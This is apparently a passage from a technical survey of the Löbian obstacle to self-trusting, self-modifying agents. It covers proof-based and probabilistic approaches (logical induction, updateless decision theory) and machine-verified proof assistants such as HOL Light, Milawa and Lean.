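Taking chocolate is a yes-or-no choice, but a real agent has to compare actions. Fallenstein and Soares study agents with a fallback action, which may be to do nothing, and an intelligent but untrusted component. This component may suggest another action, together with a proof in T that the action has at least as much expected utility as the fallback. The agent checks the proof and takes the action if the proof is correct. Anyone who believes the theorems of T can conclude that such an agent never does worse, in expectation, than its fallback.

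Suppose the agent considers a successor of the same design, whose fallback is at least as good as its own. To approve the successor, the agent must apply our argument to it, and that argument requires the theorems of the successor's theory to be true. The agent can make this argument if the successor uses a weaker theory from the descending chain, but not if the successor uses the agent's own theory.

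Adding the missing trust as an axiom makes the theory inconsistent, and Fallenstein and Soares give an example of a bad decision it would justify. An agent wants someone to press a button and does not care when. It can press the button now or do nothing, in which case it will face the same choice again with the same code. It reasons that its future self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it does nothing. The same reasoning applies at every later step, and the button is never pressed. They call this the procrastination paradox.

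An agent that reasons in plain ZFC cannot justify waiting, so it defaults to pressing the button. The Löbian obstacle leads to the right decision here, but any way around the obstacle must avoid reintroducing the paradox.

In 2013 Fallenstein found a more promising infinite sequence of theories, all of them sound, unlike those in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's first construction. Each theory proves that the next one's theorems are true, but only theorems of the form "every number passes this mechanical check". The statement "at every time t, the AI has not destroyed the world by time t" has this form if a machine can calculate how the environment behaves. Goodness in the chocolate example also has it if programs must answer the chocolate question in a fixed time, so each program can accept a successor that reasons in the next theory, and this can continue forever.

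Expected reward can also take the required form if the agent discounts later rewards so that their total is finite. "Someone will press the button at some time" does not have this form, so the chain gives an agent no reason to trust a successor to press it. Each program in the chain still rejects its own copy, because the argument from Löb's theorem applies to any consistent theory that contains arithmetic.

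### Acting on what is assertible

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) begins with a simpler problem. A machine is allowed to act once it has proved a statement A. It builds an assistant that proves theorems in the same theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine can now conclude that A is provable, but by Löb's theorem it cannot in general infer A from this, so it has to check the assistant's proof line by line.

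Allowing the machine to act when it proves that A is provable does not cover a machine that has proved "either A is true or A is provable" without knowing which. Weaver instead adds a predicate, "assertible", for statements that have a perfect rational justification. The rules let the machine infer "A is assertible" from A but not the reverse, and its logic does not assume that every statement is either assertible or not. If either of these omitted principles were added, a sentence that denies its own assertibility would cause trouble.

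Weaver proves that such a system can show that all its theorems are assertible, and that its consistency is assertible. If the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves a false arithmetical statement, or that such a statement is assertible. He then adds a rule that whenever A permits an action, "A is assertible" permits it too. This rule lets the machine act on the assistant's report. The machine can also act in the other case, because A is assertible whether it is true or provable.

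Choosing a successor is harder than approving one report, because the agent must approve every decision the successor will make. Weaver assigns the agents numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, each smaller by one than the last. The first agent may act if it proves that its action makes the goal assertible κ₁ times over, meaning "assertible that it is assertible that …". The second must prove that its action makes the goal assertible κ₂ times over, and so on. When the first agent considers activating the second, trusting the second agent's proofs adds one "assertible". Since κ₂ + 1 = κ₁, the first agent has the proof it needs.

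If the goal is that the programs take the chocolate, each agent can therefore accept a successor that uses the same formal system and has the next number in the sequence, provided the agent can also prove that the successor will act at all. Weaver's proof does not let an agent accept an exact copy of itself, because the copy's proofs would give κ₁ + 1 layers of "assertible" and no rule removes a layer.

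Ordinary whole numbers cannot decrease forever, so the symbols κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on cannot all stand for ordinary numbers, although any finite number of them can. Weaver calls his solution nonstandard and doubts that a standard one exists for the problem as posed. He also assumes without proof that his two theorems carry over to the system with these symbols. He makes a more modest suggestion too, which avoids the harder problem by restricting what the agent may rewrite. The successor could be allowed only to think and report, while the original agent keeps control of all actions.

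### Giving up introspection

In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) considers which of the assumptions behind Löb's theorem to drop. Logicians often describe an ideal agent by axioms for "the agent knows A" and "the agent believes A". A common axiom, positive introspection, says that an agent that knows A also knows that it knows A. This corresponds to condition D3 in the derivation of Löb's theorem. Ahrenbach shows that several standard logics become inconsistent if the agent can consider sentences about its own knowledge or belief.

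His two logics omit positive introspection. In one, an agent believes A only if it considers it possible that it knows A, and the other has a slightly weaker requirement. Löb's theorem can no longer be derived, but it is still an axiom that whatever the agent knows is true.

But a shorter argument still produces a contradiction for knowledge. Let L be the sentence "the agent does not know L". If the agent knew L, then L would be true and the agent would not know it, so the agent does not know L. This is L itself, so we have proved L. Ahrenbach keeps the rule that the agent knows whatever is provable in the logic, so the agent also knows L. His logics therefore do not work for knowledge in agents that can consider such sentences, which are the agents he had in mind. This argument does not affect his axioms for belief.

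The approach would be of limited use for the chocolate example anyway. Ahrenbach gives no rule for accepting successors, and a program that searches for proofs in a theory like Peano arithmetic cannot give up D3.

### Proving that a proof will exist

Payor keeps the ordinary logic and changes what Bot has to prove. Under the old definition, to prove a copy good, Bot must guarantee in advance that every proof the copy might rely on, however long, can be trusted. Payor instead requires Bot to prove that whenever the copy accepts a successor, a safety proof for that successor will exist.

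A program is certified if it takes the chocolate and, for every successor it accepts, T proves that the successor is certified. This definition refers to itself only inside "T proves that", so the diagonal lemma gives a formula that expresses it. New Bot takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when T proves that Y is certified.

To accept its copy, New Bot needs a proof that the copy takes the chocolate and that, whenever T proves Y certified, T proves Y certified. The second part is trivial, so New Bot accepts the copy. If T is sound, every chain that starts with New Bot is safe. The first successor is certified because T proves it is, so T proves the next one certified, and so on.

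Payor uses Löb's theorem to prove that New Bot also accepts the original Bot and everything Bot accepts. New Bot refuses a program that accepts any Y for which T proves that T proves Y certified. Such a program is just as safe if T is sound, but T cannot prove that everything it proves provable is provable. Payor considers the method brittle for this reason, and notes that a commenter called Giles had proposed the idea 13 years earlier.

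The new definition requires more of T than consistency. Suppose T is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, which is a consistent but unsound theory. T proves that it proves everything, so any program that takes the chocolate counts as certified in T, and New Bot would accept a program that takes the chocolate and then accepts Refuser. The original Bot would not make this mistake with the same T, because a consistent theory never proves that a bad program is good when the chocolate question has a time limit.

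Payor's method also depends on the kind of goal. It works for the chocolate because every program has to take the chocolate. Suppose instead that one press of the button by any program in the chain is enough, and call a program certified if it presses the button or hands over to a program that T proves certified. Consider Idler, which never presses and always hands over to its own copy. If T proves that Idler is certified, then Idler is certified by definition, and T can prove this implication. By Löb's theorem, T proves that Idler is certified. The procrastination paradox therefore arises again, even with a sound theory.

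### Whether self-modification needs proof

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced the 2013 draft, Yudkowsky argues that risks add up over many modifications. If each modification has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, perhaps by changing how the AI interprets its goals, the chance that at least one of a million modifications does so is about 63%. Tests on sample problems leave some such risk each time, whereas a proof leaves none if its axioms are true. Early self-modification would take place inside a computer chip, where events are predictable enough for proofs to apply. Yudkowsky claims only that something like proof may be appropriate for some kinds of self-modification at some stages.

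The calculation shows why a small risk per change is not good enough, but it does not show that proofs are available. An agent could also make fewer changes. The total risk also stays small if the risk per change falls quickly enough, as a commenter on Payor's post suggests. If the first change has a risk of one in a thousand and the risk halves with each later change, the total never exceeds two in a thousand.

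One commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that any agent that takes in information is implicitly modifying itself all the time. Training a neural network, for example, changes its weights at every step, and nobody proves anything about the individual steps. If such changes count as self-modification, learning systems routinely modify themselves without the proofs that these models require.

Other commenters tried to separate learning from self-modification. A calculator changes its memory when someone enters a number, and a Turing machine changes its tape when it writes, but the rules of both stay the same. The distinction is harder to draw for a universal Turing machine, because it reads another machine's rules from its tape, so changing the data can change the rules it carries out.

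One proof about a fixed learning rule could cover every change the rule makes, just as five checks cover every derivation in the MIU-system, so an agent that changes constantly does not necessarily need a proof for each change. The Löbian obstacle arises only when a change replaces the part of the agent that judges changes. So the objection does not show that proof is useless for learning systems in general. It is much stronger against neural networks as people train them now, because nobody has proved that their training rule preserves anything like a goal.

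Another commenter agreed that the problem was real but doubted that working on it would help. The commenter argued that there might be ten billion equally plausible models of a future AI, including one of a chess program that adjusts its own weights, so work on any single model would probably be irrelevant. Yudkowsky replied that a precise model is useful even if it is wrong, because people can then state exactly what it fails to do. He compared such a model to a description of how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power. That description is far from a working chess program, but anyone who could not give it would not understand chess well enough to write a working program.

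Yudkowsky himself pointed out that the model does not carry over directly to agents that reason with probabilities. A theorem stays proved whatever else the agent learns, but new evidence can make a probable conclusion improbable.

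## Idealised agents that trust their successors by probability

An agent that reasons with probabilities can approve a successor if it expects the successor to do at least as well as the alternatives. It does not have to prove that everything the successor concludes is true. This weakens the Löbian obstacle, which concerns what an agent can prove about proofs in its own theory. However, the agent's trust is never complete, and the known results either hold only in the limit of unlimited time or rest on strong assumptions about what the agent believes about itself.

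### Knowing one's own probabilities

If □A means "the agent gives A a probability of at least 90%", the derivation of Löb's theorem fails at condition D2, which combines A → B with A to give B. If A → B and A each have a probability of 90%, they may be false in different cases, so the probability of B may be as low as 80%. The derivation uses D2 twice, and each use can lower the probability. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

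Small doubts also add up over a chain of successors, as small risks do in Yudkowsky's argument for using proofs.

At a probability of exactly 1, D2 holds again, because an agent that is certain of A → B and of A is certain of B. This leads to a contradiction if the agent always knows for certain whether it gives a sentence a probability below 1/2. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence D equivalent to "the agent gives D a probability below 1/2". If the agent gives D a probability below 1/2, it is certain of D, so it gives D a probability of 1. If it gives D a probability of 1/2 or more, it is certain that D is false, so it gives D a probability of 0.

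Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way out, which MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem on truth. Let P(φ) be the probability that the agent gives to a sentence φ, and let the agent's language contain a symbol for P. Their reflection principle requires, for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

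if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1

If the probability an agent assigns to φ lies strictly between two fractions, the agent is certain that it does. The agent can therefore know its own probabilities as precisely as we like, but it need not know them exactly.

This small imprecision removes the contradiction. The argument above still rules out every value of P(D) except 1/2. If P(D) is 1/2, the agent is certain that P(D) lies between 0.49 and 0.51, between 0.499 and 0.501, and so on. But the principle does not require it to know whether P(D) is below 1/2. It can give that claim a probability of 1/2, the same as D, which is correct because the two are equivalent.

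The four researchers used a fixed-point theorem to prove that such probabilities exist for all sentences at once. For any candidate assignment P, they defined the set of assignments that give probability 1 to the correct intervals for P. The theorem shows that some P is in its own set. Yudkowsky notes in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that the proof does not show how to compute these probabilities.

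The agent also cannot fully endorse its own design. The reflection principle describes the agent from outside, and *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* considers a version in the agent's own language. An agent that satisfies the outer principle must give zero probability to the claim that its probabilities are both coherent (they obey the laws of probability) and consistent with the inner version. It can be certain that they are coherent, but then it must be certain that the inner version fails.

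MIRI researchers later developed reflective oracles, a related tool that lets an agent form hypotheses about agents like itself. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, objects in *Seeking Collaborators* that this tool lets a computation look ahead to the output of any computation, including itself. An agent can easily trust a successor if it can foresee everything the successor will do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft had already set a stricter requirement, the "Vingean principle", under which an agent must be able to trust a successor whose actions it cannot predict, by reasoning about the successor's general properties.

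### Betting on theorems

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a reasoner called a logical inductor, which a computer could run in principle but which is far too slow to use. It sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each sentence and revises its prices every day. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so we can read the prices as probabilities. Meanwhile, a theorem prover adds newly proved sentences to a list.

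A trader is a polynomial-time program that outputs a set of trades each day. It exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. We calculate these losses and gains for every way the sentences could be true or false that the theorem prover has not yet ruled out. The logical induction criterion is that no trader exploits the market. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, states the main theorem: for any theorem prover, some computable sequence of prices meets the criterion.

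For example, suppose one in ten of the sentences "digit number 10ⁿ of π is a 7", for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, is true, and no fast program can tell which. If the market kept pricing them at 5 cents, a trader could buy shares, wait for the theorem prover to settle them, and buy more. It would gain an average of 5 cents per share, and its total profit would grow without limit. The prices must therefore approach 10 cents, even for digits that the theorem prover will not reach for a very long time.

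Traders have to change their orders gradually as prices change. Otherwise, a trader could exploit any market by using sentences such as "on day n, the price of this sentence is below 50 cents". It would buy them below 50 cents, sell them at 50 cents or above, and win every time. A trader that must act gradually places ever smaller orders as the price nears 50 cents, so the market can avoid exploitation by pricing these sentences close to 50 cents. The restriction has the same purpose as the imprecision in the reflection principle.

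Two results about logical inductors bear on the problem of trust. In the first, the theorem prover works in Peano arithmetic, and f is any computable function, however fast it grows. On day n, the inductor prices the sentence "Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols". If Peano arithmetic is consistent, this price approaches $1 as n grows. Each of these sentences is then true, and the theorem prover eventually confirms it by a finite check. If the price kept returning to 90 cents, a trader could buy each time and make a certain profit of 10 cents.

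The inductor does not need the long proofs that Pudlák's bounds require for such sentences, because it learns from the earlier sentences, which all turned out to be true. But it does not become certain that Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction of any length. The theorem prover never proves or refutes that sentence, and the sentence's price settles strictly between $0 and $1.

The other result is that the inductor trusts its own later prices. If it learns today only that its price for A will be above 90 cents on some chosen later day, its price for A today becomes at least about 90 cents. For instance, it might price "this 1,000-digit number is prime" at 10 cents and not have time to check. If it learned that it would price the sentence above 90 cents after a year of calculation, it would raise its price now, without seeing the calculation.

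By Löb's theorem, an agent that relies on proofs in one theory can have this kind of trust only for statements it can already prove. But the inductor can trust its later price for A even while it prices A at 10 cents today.

Both results hold only in the limit. The error allowed by "about 90 cents" shrinks to zero as the days pass, but may be large on any particular day. If we replaced an inductor's prices for the first billion days with random numbers, it would still meet the criterion, because no trader can make an unlimited profit in a billion days. This is a serious gap for an agent that rewrites itself, since one bad change on an early day might prevent it from ever reaching the later ones. The second result also covers only the inductor's own later prices, not those of a successor with a different program, and it does not cover how an agent would act on its beliefs.

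### Choosing a whole policy at once

To study decisions, Demski and colleagues describe an agent by its policy, which specifies an action for every observation the agent might make. A self-modifying action forces the policy to specify particular actions for certain observations. Each self-modifying action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but changes nothing. For example, a robot might rewire its circuits with a soldering iron, or only pretend to.

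The effective policy is what remains after we replace each self-modifying action by its twin and write the forced actions directly into the policy. Here is a small example:

| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | rewire itself to press green on Tuesday | press red |
| Effective policy | pretend to rewire itself | press green |

The two policies lead to the same outward behaviour. Demski and colleagues assume that this replacement always ends in one definite policy, which rules out endless loops of self-modification.

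Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. In a standard example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that pays gains $45 on average. But under most decision theories, the agent should refuse once the coin lands heads, because paying then only loses $10. Before the toss, an agent that follows one of these theories would want to turn itself into one that pays, so its way of making decisions does not tile. A UDT agent already pays on heads, so it has no need to change.

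The version called UDT 1.1 compares whole policies and chooses the one with the highest expected utility according to its initial beliefs. Demski and colleagues assume that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility, and call this Policy Fairness. They prove that the agent then never strictly prefers a policy that modifies itself:

1. Take any self-modifying policy π, and let π′ be its effective policy.
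2. π′ contains no self-modification, so it is its own effective policy.
3. π and π′ therefore have the same effective policy and, by Policy Fairness, the same expected utility.
4. So for every self-modifying policy, there is an equally good policy without self-modification.

Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because a robot would prefer to rewire itself if an inspector paid $100 to every robot with rewired circuits. But Policy Fairness also excludes ordinary benefits, such as new software that behaves the same way and uses less electricity. The model also leaves out the usual reason for self-improvement, that a better program may find better actions, because the agent has already found the policy it considers best.

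The theorem shows only that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, so it may still do so when the options are tied. Its utility function can be anything, so the theorem also applies to an agent that wants to break as many windows as possible. Such an agent has no incentive to give up that goal, which makes it more dangerous. Even an agent with good goals may act on false beliefs, because it calculates expected utilities from those beliefs. The theorem also does not cover changes that people or hardware faults make to the agent.

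Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this theorem, because the agent settles all its actions in a single calculation. The agent has no later decision to trust, so the result does not address the problem that the Vingean principle raises.

### Choosing one action at a time

An agent using Dai's earlier version, UDT 1.0, chooses an action for one observation at a time. It picks the action with the highest expected utility, still judged by its initial beliefs, and may be unsure what it would do at other observations. This makes UDT 1.0 a better model of an agent that has to trust its later decisions, but the agent's actions at different observations can be poorly coordinated.

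Demski and colleagues give the example of an agent that must press a red or a green button. Someone then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks it to choose again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. The agent knows these rules throughout.

Suppose the agent assigns probability q to pressing red on the other occasion, whatever it does now. Pressing red is then worth 5q dollars on average, and pressing green is worth 10(1 − q) dollars, so red is better whenever q is above 2/3. If q is 0.9, red is worth $4.50 and green only $1, so the agent presses red both times and gets $5, when it could have had $10 by pressing green both times. UDT 1.1 avoids this by comparing whole policies.

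Suppose that on the first occasion the agent can also press green and rewire itself to press green on the second. This is worth $10, so the agent strictly prefers to modify itself. A theorem that rules out this preference for UDT 1.0 therefore has to assume that the agent faces no such coordination problem.

The simplest way to do so is to assume it directly. Under Demski and colleagues' Policy Coordination assumption, if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each of its actions, judged separately, is at least as good as the agent's action at that observation. The assumption fails in the button example because pressing green twice is the better policy, but pressing green looks worse each time.

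Given Policy Fairness, the proof is short. The agent's effective policy is as good as its actual policy, so each action in the effective policy is at least as good as the one the agent chose. None of these actions is self-modifying, so the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Demski and colleagues criticise their own result, saying that the agent trusts itself only because of a "bold and unjustifiable" assumption that it believes its own decisions are good.

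Their third theorem reaches the same conclusion through the agent's reasoning about how it decides. It needs five assumptions:

- Limited Self-Modification: a self-modifying action changes what the agent does at exactly one other observation, and cannot force a further self-modification.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: a self-modifying action is worth the same as its twin would be if the agent were going to take the forced action anyway.
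- Faith in Joint Argmax: suppose the agent knows only that its other action will be the one that belongs to the best pair of actions. It then expects at least as much as it would if it knew the pair.
- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the action that looks best at the other observation by itself is also the one that belongs to the best pair.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know which actions UDT 1.0 will choose.

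The proof compares a self-modifying action m with the best action that does not modify the agent. Each quantity in the table is at least as large as the one above it.

| Expected utility of | Reason |
|---|---|
| m | the starting point |
| m's twin, together with the forced action | Fine-Grained Fairness |
| the best pair of actions whose first member is not self-modifying | the twin and the forced action are one such pair |
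| the best first action, given that the other action belongs to the best pair | Faith in Joint Argmax |
| the best first action, given that the other action is the one that looks best by itself | Action Coordination |
| the best first action | Knowledge of Decision Procedure |

So m is worth no more than the best action that is not self-modifying. This comes closer to satisfying the Vingean principle, since the agent does not need to predict its other action.

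But Faith in Joint Argmax comes close to assuming the conclusion. Demski and colleagues say the agent has to know how good its next chess move will be before it knows the move, which they call almost a violation of the Vingean principle. Action Coordination is a strong assumption too, and it fails in the button example for the same reason as Policy Coordination. The proof also requires the agent to calculate expectations about its own expectations. Christiano and colleagues' reflection principle might allow this without contradiction, but nobody could compute the probabilities.

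Demski and colleagues expect that future theorems can relax, but not remove, the limit of one changed action. An agent that learns from experience can't learn whether a permanent change to itself is good, because it never sees all the consequences.

### Agents that have limited time to think

A more realistic theorem would cover an agent that has not worked out all the consequences of its beliefs. Demski and colleagues would like to combine UDT with logical induction, but a UDT agent judges every choice by its initial beliefs, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. They want the agent to use what it has since worked out whenever that would benefit it.

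Demski and colleagues illustrate the aim by changing the coin game so that the coin may be biased and the predictor first shows the agent some practice tosses. If the predictor rewards the agent for what it would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, and every bias was equally likely at the start, the agent should ignore the tosses and pay. They have not yet found conditions that make a logical inductor treat its own calculations this way.

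Another difficulty is that a UDT agent needs probabilities for its own later belief states. A sentence that lists all of an inductor's prices on some day is far longer than any sentence the inductor has priced by then. Sam Eisenstat proposed a way to choose prices for such long sentences, so that each daily change in prices amounts to learning a new fact. Demski and colleagues consider the proposal incomplete because its conditions allow the inductor to be certain that its prices will never change.

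In *Understanding Trust Project Update* (January 2026), Demski calls his next paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), an incremental improvement. In the earlier theorems, self-modifying actions form a separate class, and their effects are certain. In the newer paper, the agent assigns every action some probability of disrupting its own computation, which is more realistic because a robot can damage its circuits by walking into a wall.

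According to Demski's notes (abramdemski, 2025), the paper grew out of Garrabrant's idea that instances of a UDT agent might communicate. In the button example, the first instance could press green and leave a message saying so. The second would then press green too, because red could no longer earn anything.

*Understanding Trust* requires Faith in Joint Argmax to hold exactly. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned note without peer review, allows the agent's expectation to fall short by some amount ε. The third theorem's proof uses the assumption only once, so a self-modifying action can then be better than the alternatives by at most ε, which is easy to confirm from the table above. The note also argues that, if an agent repeatedly makes the same kind of decision, the average error tends to zero under further conditions. One version requires the agent to keep trying every combination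 of actions forever, which would be unacceptable if some combinations were catastrophic.

An average that goes to zero is also a weak guarantee. Suppose the agent strictly prefers to modify itself only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. By round one million it has had this preference 20 times. The average goes to zero even though the preference keeps recurring, and one of these modifications could be irreversible.

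Demski writes in *Seeking Collaborators* that he has lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem. He thinks that probabilistic results can be strong enough, that their solutions look less suspicious, and that maximising expected value describes agents better than proving a safety condition for every action. But the probabilistic theorems establish only what an agent prefers, given its own beliefs and goals, whereas proofs in a sound theory guarantee what Bot's successors do in the chocolate example.

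His more recent work addresses this difference more directly. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a page from a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, reports that he now gives less priority to perfecting decision theory. He models human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, and asks when the first should trust the second. The self-trust theorem does not answer this question, because it covers only an inductor's trust in its own future prices.

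## Proof assistants verified by proof assistants

Proof assistants such as Lean are formal systems in everyday use. Users keep adding definitions to them and developers keep changing their code, so a proof that one of them never accepts a contradiction has to deal with both incompleteness and modification. Researchers have completed machine-checked proofs of this kind for a few proof assistants, one of which replaces its own proof checker.

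### What a fault in the kernel does

People rarely write out every step of a proof in Lean. They call tactics, programs that search for proofs, and a smaller program called the kernel checks each step of the result against the rules of the logic. As *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains, anyone who relies on a Lean proof has to trust the kernel, but not the tools that produced the proof. A faulty tactic may fail to find a proof, but a correct kernel will reject any invalid proof it produces.

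A soundness bug is a fault that lets the kernel accept a proof of False. A contradiction implies every statement, so anyone who exploits the bug can "prove" any statement. Discovering the bug does not make earlier theorems false, and a proof that didn't use it will pass again when a repaired kernel rechecks it. Until then, the kernel's acceptance of a proof doesn't by itself show that the theorem follows from the axioms.

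Harrison, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, distinguishes errors in the logic from errors in the code that implements it. His examples come from the HOL (higher-order logic) family of provers. In early versions, the logic allowed a definition to mention a type variable that did not appear in the type of the new constant. Suppose we define c as "any two objects of type α are equal", where α can be any type. Then c is true if α has only one element and false if α is the type of truth values. Since c is the same constant in both cases, the logic is inconsistent. In an example of a coding error, the program failed to rename variables during a substitution, although the logic required it.

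### HOL Light in HOL Light

John Harrison, then at Intel, published his verification of HOL Light in 2006. Its kernel consists of about 400 lines of code in the programming language OCaml, and its logic has ten rules of inference and three mathematical axioms. He described both the logic and the code in HOL Light itself. By Gödel's second theorem, he could not expect to prove there that HOL is consistent, so he proved two similar results:

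| System proved consistent | System used for the proof |
|---|---|
| HOL without the axiom of infinity | HOL |
| HOL | HOL with a new axiom about large sets |

Both proofs use truth as the invariant. Harrison interprets each type as a set, so he needs a set large enough to contain the interpretations of all the types. Without the axiom of infinity, the basic types and every type built from them can be finite, so any infinite set is large enough, and HOL has infinite sets.

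With the axiom of infinity, the types include one as large as the set of natural numbers, one as large as the set of all subsets of the natural numbers, and so on. HOL cannot prove that any single set is large enough for all of these types. The new axiom states that such a set exists, which standard set theory can prove.

The first result is good evidence against the bugs that people worry about, though someone who doubts HOL might see little value in either result. Harrison replies that almost all known implementation bugs in HOL Light and its relatives involved renaming variables, and these bugs lead to a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity.

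HOL Light may also have accepted the consistency proof only because of a soundness bug. Harrison thinks a bug nobody had noticed elsewhere is unlikely to affect this particular proof. He adds that HOL Light can export its proofs to Isabelle/HOL, a prover with a similar logic but very different code. These answers are good if bugs only affect proofs by accident, but weaker if someone is searching for a bug to exploit.

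Harrison calls his model of the code imperfect. It leaves out some optimisations and does not properly handle functions that may run forever. It also leaves out the rules for defining new constants and types, which matters more for modification. He therefore verified a logic with a fixed language, whereas the real HOL Light's language grows with every definition.

### Covering definitions that nobody has written yet

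Ramana Kumar and colleagues added the missing rules, working in HOL4, another prover of the same family. They proved that if a set of definitions has a model, it still has one after adding any definition that the rules allow. The proof has one case for each kind of definition, so it covers all future definitions. For HOL with the axiom of infinity, the result assumes that a large enough universe of sets exists, which HOL4 cannot prove without further axioms.

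They also wrote a kernel based on HOL Light's in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, and proved that the kernel follows the rules. Candle, a copy of HOL Light that Kumar and others completed in 2022, extends the guarantee to the machine code of the whole prover. Every theorem the program exports is valid in higher-order logic, provided HOL4 and the model of the processor are correct.

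The rules for definitions have to be exactly right, as Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu found in Isabelle/HOL. Isabelle lets users declare a constant first and define it later. In 2015 Kunčar and Popescu described a contradiction that takes three steps:

1. Declare a constant c that is either true or false, without defining it.
2. Define a type T whose elements correspond to the members of the set {True, c}. The rules allow this because the set is not empty.
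3. Define c as "T has two different elements".

If c is true, the set is {True}, so T has one element and c is false. If c is false, the set is {True, False}, so T has two elements and c is true.

Each definition is harmless by itself. The type T exists whichever value c has, and c could safely describe any type that did not depend on c. Isabelle checked for circular definitions, but it followed dependencies only between constants, so it did not detect this circle, which passes through a type.

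Kunčar and Popescu proposed that Isabelle should follow dependencies through types as well and reject any that never end. They proved that definitions cannot introduce a contradiction if they pass this test and do not define the same thing twice. Isabelle's developers adopted the stricter check, and other researchers later verified a version of the consistency proof in HOL4.

Isabelle's check also rejects some circular definitions that cause no contradiction. For example, if step 3 instead defined c as "T has at least one element", c would be true and T would have one element, which is consistent. The user loses little when Isabelle rejects this definition, because they can define c as true instead.

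### A prover that replaces its checker

In these systems, users add definitions but the proof checker stays the same. Milawa, which Jared Davis built for his 2009 doctoral thesis, changes the checker as well. Its first checker accepts only primitive steps, each of which applies a single rule of the logic, so proofs of interesting theorems are extremely long. A user can define a new checker that accepts larger steps, such as a whole series of rewrites. The kernel starts using it once the current checker has accepted a proof of this statement:

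if the new checker accepts a proof of A, then A has a proof in primitive steps.

Davis repeated this until he reached level 11, where the checker accepts steps that split a problem into cases, rewrite formulas under conditions, or use induction.

Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the statement is only that A is provable. Milawa's logic never has to prove "if A is provable, then A", because the kernel makes that step when it records A as a theorem. Payor's New Bot similarly accepts a successor because it can prove that certain other proofs will exist.

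As with New Bot, the method is safe only if the logic is both consistent and sound. In 2014 Davis and Magnus Myreen used HOL4, whose logic is stronger than Milawa's, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound and that the kernel's 1,700 lines of Lisp implement it correctly.

They combined this with an earlier proof about the runtime, the 7,500-line machine-code program that runs the Lisp code. The final theorem is that Milawa, run on this program, never reports a false statement as proved. The theorem assumes that HOL4 and the processor model are correct. The runtime is practical enough to have checked a 4-gigabyte collection of Milawa proofs.

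Milawa's later checkers accept shorter proofs than the first checker, but they prove no theorem that it could not prove in principle. The part of the kernel that approves new checkers never changes. Milawa is therefore a working example of self-modification with a fixed approval mechanism, and it does not solve the problem of an agent that replaces that mechanism or moves to a stronger theory.

### Trusting proofs inside HOL

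Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) tried to let a prover infer A from "A is provable" within its own logic. They distinguish the inner HOL, the logic described inside the prover, from the outer HOL, the logic the prover uses. By Löb's theorem, the outer HOL needs some assumption that the inner HOL lacks. They assume a "large enough" type, which they try to make equivalent to a strongly inaccessible cardinal, the same kind of infinite size that appeared in the descending chain of theories.

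The proof starts from Harrison's description of HOL in HOL and first shows that if the inner HOL proves a statement A, then A is true in a model. This does not yet prove A itself, because the symbols in A might mean something different in the model. The software therefore constructs, for each A, a separate proof that A means the same thing inside and outside the model. Separate proofs are needed because Tarski's theorem rules out a single statement that covers every A.

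An agent that used this method once would have to trust a successor with a weaker theory, as in the descending chain. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore also implemented a form of parametric polymorphism, the construction with the unspecified number κ. This construction requires an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals, so the agent can preserve its theory's strength only by making a stronger assumption at the start.

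### Lean and Rocq

Lean has a much richer logic than HOL. Mario Carneiro proved on paper that an earlier version, Lean 3, is consistent, assuming set theory with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals. Nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during that version's lifetime.

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) examines how much a Lean proof that a program is safe depends on such a result. If "safe" means that every number passes some mechanical check, the proof can be trusted as long as Lean's logic is consistent, because Lean could confirm any counterexample by calculation. Other claims require the logic to be sound.

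Lean 4 changed Lean's logic by adding support for large numbers and more complicated data types, among other features. These additions introduced some soundness bugs. Carneiro (2024) explains in *Lean4Lean* that the old consistency proof no longer applies directly.

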